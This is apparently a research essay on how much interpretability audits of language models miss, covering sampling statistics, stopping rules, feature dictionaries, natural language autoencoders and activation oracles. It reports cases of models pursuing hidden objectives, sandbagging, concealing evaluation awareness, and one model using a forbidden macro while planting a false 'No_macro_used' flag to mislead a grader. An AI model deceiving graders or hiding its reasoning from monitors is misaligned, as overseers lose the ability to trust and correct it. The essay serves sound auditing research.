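An auditor who searches feature labels also has to guess someone else's wording. Salton (1986) listed common ways to broaden a search, such as adding synonyms and related terms, but these also produce more to read. Some single terms in the lawsuit matched over 10,000 documents. The study covers one lawsuit and a search system from the 1980s. Current tools are better, but their users still don't know how much they have missed unless someone measures it.

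### Sampling the unread features

The most direct check is to read a random sample of what the team left unread. Lawyers call this an elusion test, because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the search. According to the law firm Sidley, a court in a US patent case about a neck-worn fan ordered the plaintiff to sample both the documents its search terms had missed and those its reviewers had rejected. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a judge who ordered an elusion test for a keyword search.

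Suppose an auditor reads $n$ randomly chosen features and finds nothing. If a share $p$ of the unread features were relevant, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the rule of three, an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Reading 600 features at five minutes each takes 50 hours and, with no finds, gives a limit of 0.5%. In the lawyers' collection of 40,000 documents, that would leave at most 200 relevant ones. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 12 million live features, it could leave as many as 60,000. Lowering that number to 100 would take about 360,000 readings with no finds, which is 30,000 hours or 15 working years. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document review, also notes that sampling becomes more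 burdensome as relevant documents become rarer.

Finding one relevant feature in the sample of 600 doesn't help much. The best estimate for the whole dictionary is then 20,000 relevant features, but the 95% interval runs from about 500 to 110,000.

The test works better on a smaller pool. Suppose a team reads the top 1,000 features on its list and then samples 600 of the next 9,000. If none of the 600 is relevant, the 9,000 probably contain at most 45 relevant features. This is good evidence that the team did not stop reading much too early, although the sample doesn't cover features further down the list.

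These limits cover only features the reader would recognise as relevant. If the reader recognises 70% of the relevant features, the limit of 60,000 rises to about 86,000. A sample of unread features also leaves out any that someone has already read and wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. In a feature audit, a second person could reread some of the features the first dismissed.

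Sampling transcripts has the same weakness when the behaviour is rare. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic considers a model that takes a harmful action so rarely that it happens a few times in deployment but never in testing. The card's behavioural audit has about 4,100 test sessions per model. A model that misbehaved at random in one session out of 100,000 would have a 96% chance of misbehaving in none of them.

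### Comparing what two auditors found

Capture-recapture is a method from ecology. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two auditors can do something similar if they search separately. If one finds $n_1$ relevant features, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

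Suppose Ana finds 12 features and Ben finds 10, with four in common. Ben has found a third of Ana's features. If he has also found a third of all the relevant features, there are 30 in total. Together they have found 18, so 12 would remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard correction for small counts gives a total of 27.6 with a standard error of almost 7, so the true total could easily be anywhere from 18 to about 41.

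The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which they are not if both auditors read the same ranked list. Suppose a dictionary has 60 relevant features, 20 of which are on the list. If each auditor finds 12 of those 20, they will have about seven in common. The estimate is then about 20, which is the number on the list, and it leaves out the other 40 relevant features.

The estimate can be too low even for the list itself, because some features are easier to notice than others. If 30 features are relevant, and both auditors always notice ten of them but each notices only one in ten of the rest, the estimate is only 14. Auditors who discuss their finds as they go also increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

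Near-duplicate features cause an error in the other direction, because two auditors may find different features for the same concept. If two of the four matches between Ana and Ben were missed for this reason, the estimate would double to 60. It is therefore better to count concepts than features.

A related method needs only one human reader. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, had five ranking programs take turns proposing documents. Their estimate of the total depends on how many relevant documents only one program proposed ($f_1$) and how many exactly two did ($f_2$):

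$$\hat{N} = n + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of relevant documents found so far. If many of these were proposed by only one program, that suggests there are others that no program proposed. In their example, a simulated reader judged 500 of 2,481 documents and found 92 relevant ones. Of these, 40 were proposed by exactly one program and 33 by exactly two, which gives an estimate of 116 relevant documents in total, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145. The true number was 120.

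An audit team could replace the five programs with different ranking rules, such as activation strength, change after training and attribution, and record which rules put each find on the list. Bron and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, because some documents are harder to find than others. An estimate for features would probably be further below the true number, because all the rankings may use the same text and so miss the same triggers. Several copies of one AI agent are also a poor substitute for independent auditors, because they tend to start from the same ideas.

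### Planting features to find

An audit team can have an outsider plant a known number of items, as airports do with fake weapons, and count how many the team finds. This measures the recall of the whole process, including the filters, ranking, labels and readers. It can also show which stages lose items, as in this invented example.

| Stage | Planted features remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 20 |
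| Active on the chosen text | 16 |
| Kept by the filters | 14 |
| Ranked above the cut-off | 11 |
| Opened after someone read the label | 10 |
| Recognised as relevant | 9 |

Overall recall is 45%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 68%. The team missed more features because of its choice of text than for any other reason, so it should add more varied prompts before spending more hours on reading.

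Recall also helps in interpreting an audit that found no real problems. If the team has a 45% chance of finding each relevant feature, independently of the others, the chance of missing all $k$ of them is $0.55^k$. For five features that is 5%, so there are probably fewer than five. If recall is at the low end of its interval, there are probably fewer than 12. Both limits are far below the limit of 60,000 from the random sample.

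Using recall on planted features to estimate what an audit missed relies on a strong assumption, that the planted features are as hard to find as real ones. Auditing games suggest that planted behaviours are often easier to find. Several real features may also depend on the same trigger, so a team that never supplies it will miss them all. It is therefore safer to treat recall on planted features as an upper limit on recall for real ones.

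How the items are planted determines which stages the test covers. The outsider could train harmless quirks into a copy of the model and have the team audit the copy. This tests every stage, but a dictionary trained on the original model may have no features for the quirks. The outsider could instead add the pages of some known features to the reading list, which is easier but tests only the labels and the readers.

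Real problems are better test items if the team has any. In the target method, used in legal and medical searches, a reader samples documents at random until they have found a set number of relevant ones, often ten. The search then starts from scratch and stops once it has found all ten again. A search with only 70% recall would find all ten less than 3% of the time. This method isn't practical for features, because finding ten relevant ones at random would take about 1.2 million readings if 100 of the 12 million were relevant. But a team could check whether the feature search finds problems already discovered in other ways, such as cheating that left evidence in the model's code.

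### Rules for when to stop

In a systematic review, researchers try to gather all the studies on a medical question. Software ranks thousands of abstracts by likely relevance, and people read down the list until they meet a stopping rule. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row, such as 50 or 200. Bron and colleagues report that this often leads to low recall or saves little work. The rule would work even less well for auditing features. If one feature in 1,000 on a list is relevant, there is an 82% chance that the first 200 are all irrelevant, so an auditor following the rule would usually stop before finding anything.

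Stopping rules with statistical guarantees are safer but less efficient. Bron and colleagues describe one that switches to random sampling near the end of the review. It missed its 95% recall target in 0.59% of runs, but saved only 17% of the work on average.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping when the decision is settled, even if many relevant studies remain unread. They tried this on 135 sets of studies about the accuracy of medical tests, where the decision was whether a test met a fixed standard, such as detecting at least 75% of cases. Their confidence boundary rule stops when the 95% confidence interval for the test's accuracy no longer includes the standard. The table gives ranges where results differed between their two accuracy measures.

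| Stopping rule | Documents left unread | Relevant studies found | Same decision as with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target method with three known studies | 49% | 99.9% | 99.6–100% |
| Knee rule, which stops when new finds become much rarer | 75% | 91% | 98–99% |
| Confidence boundary | 74–85% | 31–42% | 93–97% |

With the confidence boundary, reviewers would have found less than half of the relevant studies and still usually made the same decision. But for estimates of the share of cases that a test detects, the knee rule saved slightly more reading and agreed with the full evidence 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the confidence boundary.

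In a medical review, each new study adjusts an average, so the unread ones seldom change the decision and reviewers can stop early. An audit team can stop early only if it finds a problem. A single confirmed hidden goal may be enough to delay a release, and the team can then stop searching and investigate it. A team that wants to clear a model still needs an estimate of the search's recall, because one unread feature could overturn the verdict.

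### Dividing a fixed budget

Most audits probably stop when the hours run out, so auditors have to decide how to divide them. Reading features from the top of the list finds the most problems, but auditors also need a random sample to estimate how many remain. Suppose a team has 160 hours, enough for 1,920 features at five minutes each, and divides them as follows.

| Part of the ranking | Features in it | Read | Relevant features found | Estimated total |
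|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Just below | 99,000 | 600, at random | 2 | 330 |
| Everything else | 11.9 million | 320, at random | 0 | unknown, at most about 110,000 |

The two finds in the middle group suggest that it contains about 330 relevant features, with a 95% interval from 40 to 1,200. If the team had spent all its hours reading down from the top, it would have read 920 features from the middle group and probably found at least three relevant ones instead of two. But by sampling randomly, the team learned that its top 1,000 held only a small share of the relevant features, which it could not have known from the eight finds at the top.

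The 320 readings from the bottom group are too few for a useful estimate, but they can reveal a serious failure of the ranking. If 1% of the group's features were relevant, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Doubling the sample would lower the upper limit only to about 56,000, so the extra hours are better spent on higher-ranked groups.

Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, use a smoother version of this division. Every document has some chance of being selected, which is higher near the top of the ranking. Each find counts as one divided by that chance, so a feature with a 1% chance would count as 100. This gives an unbiased estimate of the total, although a single find from far down the list can change it a lot.

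Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found that more sampling reduced the total work of a review in almost all scenarios, because a better estimate of recall let reviewers stop sooner after reaching their target. A feature audit is unlikely to save time this way, since it will seldom get close to such a target. The main benefit is a verdict that better reflects what the audit missed. It seems reasonable to start by giving about half of the hours to the top of the list, a third to the features just below and the rest to everything else. A team that trusts its ranking less should move hours from the top to the random draws.

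### What an audit should report

Readers can estimate what an audit missed only if the audit report states:

- which dictionary the team used, including its size and the layer it came from
- what text the team ran the model on, and how much
- which filters removed features before anyone read them
- how the team ranked the remaining features
- where it cut the list
- how many features someone read, counting labels and full pages separately
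- who or what read them
- how many hours the reading took

Auditors should report the results of any random sample or planted test alongside their findings. Readers can use the random sample to put a limit on how much the audit missed, and the planted test to judge how far to trust the people and software that did the searching.

Anthropic's system cards give some of these facts. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most specific about features, giving the dictionary's approximate size, the test texts and the cut-off. The table shows what three cards from 2026 state about work on model internals. Anthropic compared SAE features between checkpoints for Claude Opus 4.6, and used them as alarms during training for Claude Mythos Preview. The September card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, relies on written descriptions of activations, so it has no dictionary to report.

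| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | size not given | size not given, layer about two thirds of the way through the model | does not apply |
| Text | kinds of test named, amount not given | samples from training, amount not given | transcripts already flagged, number not given |
| Filters | none described | list of concepts, then removal of uninteresting clusters | earlier behavioural monitoring |
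| Ranking rule | rise or fall in activation | highest activation in each transcript | none described |
| Cut-off | "top" features, number not given | 99th percentile, then the most concerning clusters | not given |
| Number read | not given | not given | not given |
| Reader | staff | Claude, then staff | an AI investigator and Claude, then staff |
| Hours | not given | not given | not given |

Anthropic describes its review of transcripts more precisely. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript that scored above a stated threshold. The September card gives sample sizes of 500 and 300 for a similar check. It also lists seven possible blind spots of Anthropic's behavioural audit, including very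 long conversations and languages other than English.

The check on Claude Opus 4.6 found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, the rate in those tests was therefore probably below 0.3%, provided that the grader would have recognised sandbagging. The system card also reports no "particularly concerning patterns" among the top features, but readers can't do the same calculation for them because the card doesn't give the number of features that staff read.

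## Whether attention is the real limit

If reading time is what limits a feature audit, auditors with more hours or a better reading order should find more problems. Suppose a model has one problem that features could reveal. The chance that an audit finds it is roughly

$$P = D \times S \times H$$

where $D$ is the chance that the dictionary has a feature for the problem and the chosen text activates it, $S$ is the chance that someone reads that feature, and $H$ is the chance that the reader then works out what is wrong. Hours and triage mostly raise $S$. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, the audit succeeds 9% of the time. Reading every feature would raise this to 30%, while a perfect dictionary would raise it only to 15% and a perfect reader to 18%. Attention is the limit in that case. If good triage has already brought $S$ to 0.8, the audit starts at 24%, and reading everything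 adds only six percentage points, while a perfect reader would double the success rate.

Some results in earlier sections fit the attention claim. Sorting transcripts by score exposed saboteurs that did not show up in an agent's overall reports, and a longer reading list in OpenAI's persona study would have included more of the important features. But nobody seems to have given auditors different amounts of time with the same list of features, so this evidence is indirect.

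### Concepts the dictionary lacks

An auditor can't find a feature that the dictionary doesn't have, however many features they read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the model from Anthropic's March 2025 game, a model that exploits the mistakes of reward models. They report that earlier AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents that taught the model about those mistakes, and failed with an SAE trained on other text. Their own SAE, trained on generic text, did not reliably help either. The agents' reports cited features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for the idea connecting them.

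Dictionaries for the same model can also contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with one in the reference dictionary, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as recovered if both pairings chose the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The table shows two types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

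| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: recovered | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so a standard quality check would not have revealed the disagreement. Having the same partner is also weak evidence that features mean the same thing. For example, one feature for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions was paired with a feature for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

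The study varied the amount of training data and did not include a second reference run, so it doesn't show how much two full-size dictionaries would differ. They might differ a lot. Two of the three feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. The runs therefore probably started from the same random weights, and runs with different starting weights could agree even less.

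One reply is that the dictionaries contain the same information and differ only in how they divide it up. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from 96 random starting points. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they covered did, much as two maps can describe the same town using different axes. This is more reassuring for a team that trains a probe on the activations than for someone who reads features one at a time, who may find the concept they want split between several labels in one dictionary and under its own label in another.

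A team can train more dictionaries to find features that a single dictionary misses. If each run has a 30% chance of producing a clear feature for some concept, three independent runs have a 66% chance of producing at least one. But the team then has three times as many features to read, which makes the attention problem worse.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are legible without a learned dictionary, and that the field misread the evidence for superposition. An early image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The essay presents this view as a working hypothesis, and says that most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters are now understandable too. If that is right,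 disagreement between dictionaries would no longer be a problem, since a network has only one set of neurons. But people would still have many neurons to read, about 50 million in a trillion-parameter model at roughly 20,000 parameters per neuron.

### Getting from a clue to the right idea

Agents in *AuditBench* sometimes saw a revealing feature and never followed it up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case where giving agents more evidence made them less successful. Their agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could search the audited model's training data. Agents limited to the pretraining text, which included the documents about reward models, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. When agents could also search the data from later training, they found the cause less often, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from later training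 and mostly searched there.

The second group had access to the same documents and could have run the same search, so its problem was a wrong idea about where to look. This is hard to separate from a shortage of attention, though, because an auditor with enough hours might eventually exhaust the wrong place and try another. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) makes a related point about the March 2025 game. Researchers who knew the answer later found that examining the training data and SAE features were the most effective of eight techniques, but keyword searches required knowing what to look for.

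A direct test would be to give auditors only the relevant features and count how many identify the problem. This would measure $H$ alone. If most auditors still failed, longer reading lists would waste time, and teams should spend the hours generating and testing hypotheses instead.

### Reading the transcript instead

Features may also add little to what auditors can learn from a model's behaviour. In the March 2025 game, one team had no SAE features but could search the training data and sample freely from the model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the team found the hidden objective by starting the model's answer with the opening of a private note about what not to mention.

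The broadest test so far is CHIVE (Karvonen et al., August 2026), the source of the random-number example described earlier. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 answers to each. An investigator agent flags unexpected behaviour and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

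These experiments supply questions with known answers. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The SAE tool returned the 15 strongest features at up to 32 tokens per call, so an agent could see up to 2,400 labelled features for each question.

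None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, after Claude Fable 5 optimised each tool's prompts and settings overnight, and when the researchers changed how many tokens and calls the agents could use. That last test seems to be the closest anyone has come to varying the amount of reading, and its result is evidence against attention being the limit on this task.

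The tools' output almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, a language model judged that the output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. The agents had to guess the link from clues that were usually visible in the transcript anyway. So CHIVE supports the view that hypotheses are the bottleneck about as much as the view that features add little.

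This test differs from an audit for hidden goals in important ways. The behaviours were mostly simple, and their causes were all in the prompt, where anyone reading the transcript could see them. The agents also weren't allowed to steer the model, because steering would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues say their results neither validate nor invalidate the use of these tools in Anthropic's system cards. But they point out that most case studies in those cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools added.

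Simple methods also do well at comparing two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts. In the LLM method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped them into general hypotheses. In the SAE method, a reader model with an SAE processed both sets of answers, and the features whose frequency differed most became hypotheses. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the LLM method's hypotheses were more general. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the LLM method found that one version used more tables, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the LLM method found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

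This result doesn't carry over to crosscoders, because the SAE analysed the answers of the models under comparison rather than their activations. Both methods were therefore limited to what the models wrote. Neither found that one model had been trained to assume its user was female, and Kempf and colleagues later found that this assumption never appeared in the model's answers to those prompts.

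### What the text leaves out

Researchers have detected that kind of hidden assumption from activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested models from the same family, each trained to assume one gender for the user and deny knowing it. Both an SAE method and their own tool could recover the assumption, but the researchers had an advantage because they knew to ask about gender.

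Evaluation awareness is a more practical case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that it represented a conversation as a test. They used a tool to describe in words the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote anything about being tested. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, they found signs in two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

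The model's true belief isn't observable, so they checked the measurement indirectly. The measurement fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. On the blackmail test, though, the model's own text revealed awareness more often than the activations did. The 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned this awareness, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not show it.

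Sometimes the text shows the misconduct and the activations help explain it. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false variable, but would have had to guess why the model added it.

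The text a model writes may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, methods that do worse than reading transcripts today could outperform it in a year or two. That would strengthen the case for reading activations, but not necessarily for reading them as features.

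### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves", because someone has to interpret their output. Its alternative is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the audited model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation, here meaning the full list of numbers at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the rebuilt version, training minimises the average squared error

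$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

This is an SAE's reconstruction goal with English in place of a dictionary. Researchers measure success by the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The text therefore leaves out 20% to 40% of the variance, and an auditor can't know what that part contains.

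In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs helped researchers explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that obviously suggested it. The later word "vodka" looked like a possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Asking a specific question or searching for a feature probably wouldn't have led them there as quickly.

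In a second case, the auditors rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that it represented the mismatch only when giving its answer. To help check this hypothesis, the team traced the computation through SAE features, which showed the same early calculation.

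An activation oracle answers questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about a million examples, such as questions about a hidden instruction or about the words before and after a passage. The user writes a question with placeholder tokens, and software adds the activations under study, $v$, to the oracle's own activations, $h$, at those positions:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

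The added part is scaled to be as large as what was already there. On models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That is a clear improvement, but an auditor who didn't know the word would still get a wrong answer about four times out of five. The oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, so its wrong answers can look like its right ones.

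Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have read the transcript instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested for this with models that had learned facts about invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state a fact such as their favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can recover some information that isn't in the text, though not reliably.

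Both tools can produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such claims at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce them. General themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Oracles can be harder to check because the question suggests an answer. When the researchers asked one to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated answer about making a brand name memorable.

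### One description per token

With these tools, auditors no longer have to interpret a feature from its examples, but they still have a lot to read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 1,000-token transcript produces half a million tokens of description, or roughly 375,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes 25 hours. Reading the transcript's feature activations instead, with 100 active features per token and ten seconds for each, would take about 278 hours. Even 25 hours is impractical for about two pages of text.

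Auditors therefore have to sample tokens or let another model read the descriptions. If a worrying representation shows up at 1% of the tokens in a transcript, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to grade the descriptions for evaluation awareness, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186. That grader looked for one known concept, which is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar problem.

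An oracle can reduce the reading to a single answer, but only if someone asks the right question, while an NLA needs no question but produces far more to read. Auditors also have to check what they read. They can check claims about the text against the transcript, but they need a separate experiment to check a claim about what the model was planning.

The early results are mixed. In the repeat of the March 2025 game, agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The comparison was slightly uneven because the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which gave it some knowledge of the documents that the SAE's training text lacked. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mostly helped them recognise what the habits had in common, which suggests it improved $H$ more than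 $S$. On CHIVE, NLAs and oracles helped no more than SAEs.

Compute limits where teams can use NLAs. Running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts above about 10,000 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule it out for monitoring a whole training run. SAEs and probes need little enough compute that they might scale to a whole run. A team could use them to choose passages for an NLA to describe, but it would miss anything the SAEs and probes didn't pick out.

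The large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's long-term goal had been to split models into interpretable components and explain how these interact, but the team now puts more effort into catching misalignment that models don't verbalise and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

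Anthropic also continues to develop other ways to read activations. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into words from the model's vocabulary, without an SAE. These changes reflect where researchers expect the most progress, but they don't show that SAE audits fail because the dictionaries are poor rather than because too few people are available to read the features.

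Some uses of a model's internals require almost no reading. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. The team had to know that evaluation awareness was worth suppressing, but nobody had to read through a feature dictionary to run the test.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

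Each explanation predicts that a different change would help auditors most.

| If the main limit is | This should help most | This should help little |
|---|---|---|
| attention | more reading hours or a better ranking | a second dictionary read in the same hours |
| the dictionary | an SAE trained on text that contains the concept | more hours with the old SAE |
| forming hypotheses | a list of candidate problems to test | a longer reading list |
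| the value of features over text | more test conversations | any access to features |
| the format of the evidence | written descriptions in place of features | a better ranking of features |

The most informative design would vary reading time and ranking independently. Half the auditors would have time to read 200 features and half would have time for 1,000. Within each half, some would get a well-ranked list and others the same list shuffled. If attention is the limit, extra reading time should help a lot with the shuffled list and less with the ranked one, because good ranking partly substitutes for reading time. If extra time doesn't help with either list, something else is the limit. All auditors should get the same amount of time to test their ideas on the model. Otherwise, extra time could help by allowing more testing rather than more reading.

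Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would see only transcripts, which would show how much the features help. The other would receive only the few relevant features, to show how often people draw the right conclusion once they have the evidence. The test set should also include harmless models, to measure false alarms, and some natural behaviours whose causes researchers have confirmed by editing prompts, as CHIVE does.

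The main obstacle is the number of auditors. A study needs about 94 audits at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%. A design with two lengths and two rankings can use every audit for both comparisons, so it needs 188 in total. At ten hours each, that is 1,880 hours, nearly a working year of expert time. Detecting whether hours matter more with the shuffled list would take about four times as many audits if the difference between the two effects is also 20 points.

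AI agents could run the full design cheaply, as they did for *AuditBench*, with a token limit instead of a time limit. The results would apply directly to audits by agents, which are becoming more common. Because people and agents may well have different limits, a smaller study with human auditors could repeat the two or three comparisons where the agents showed the largest effects.
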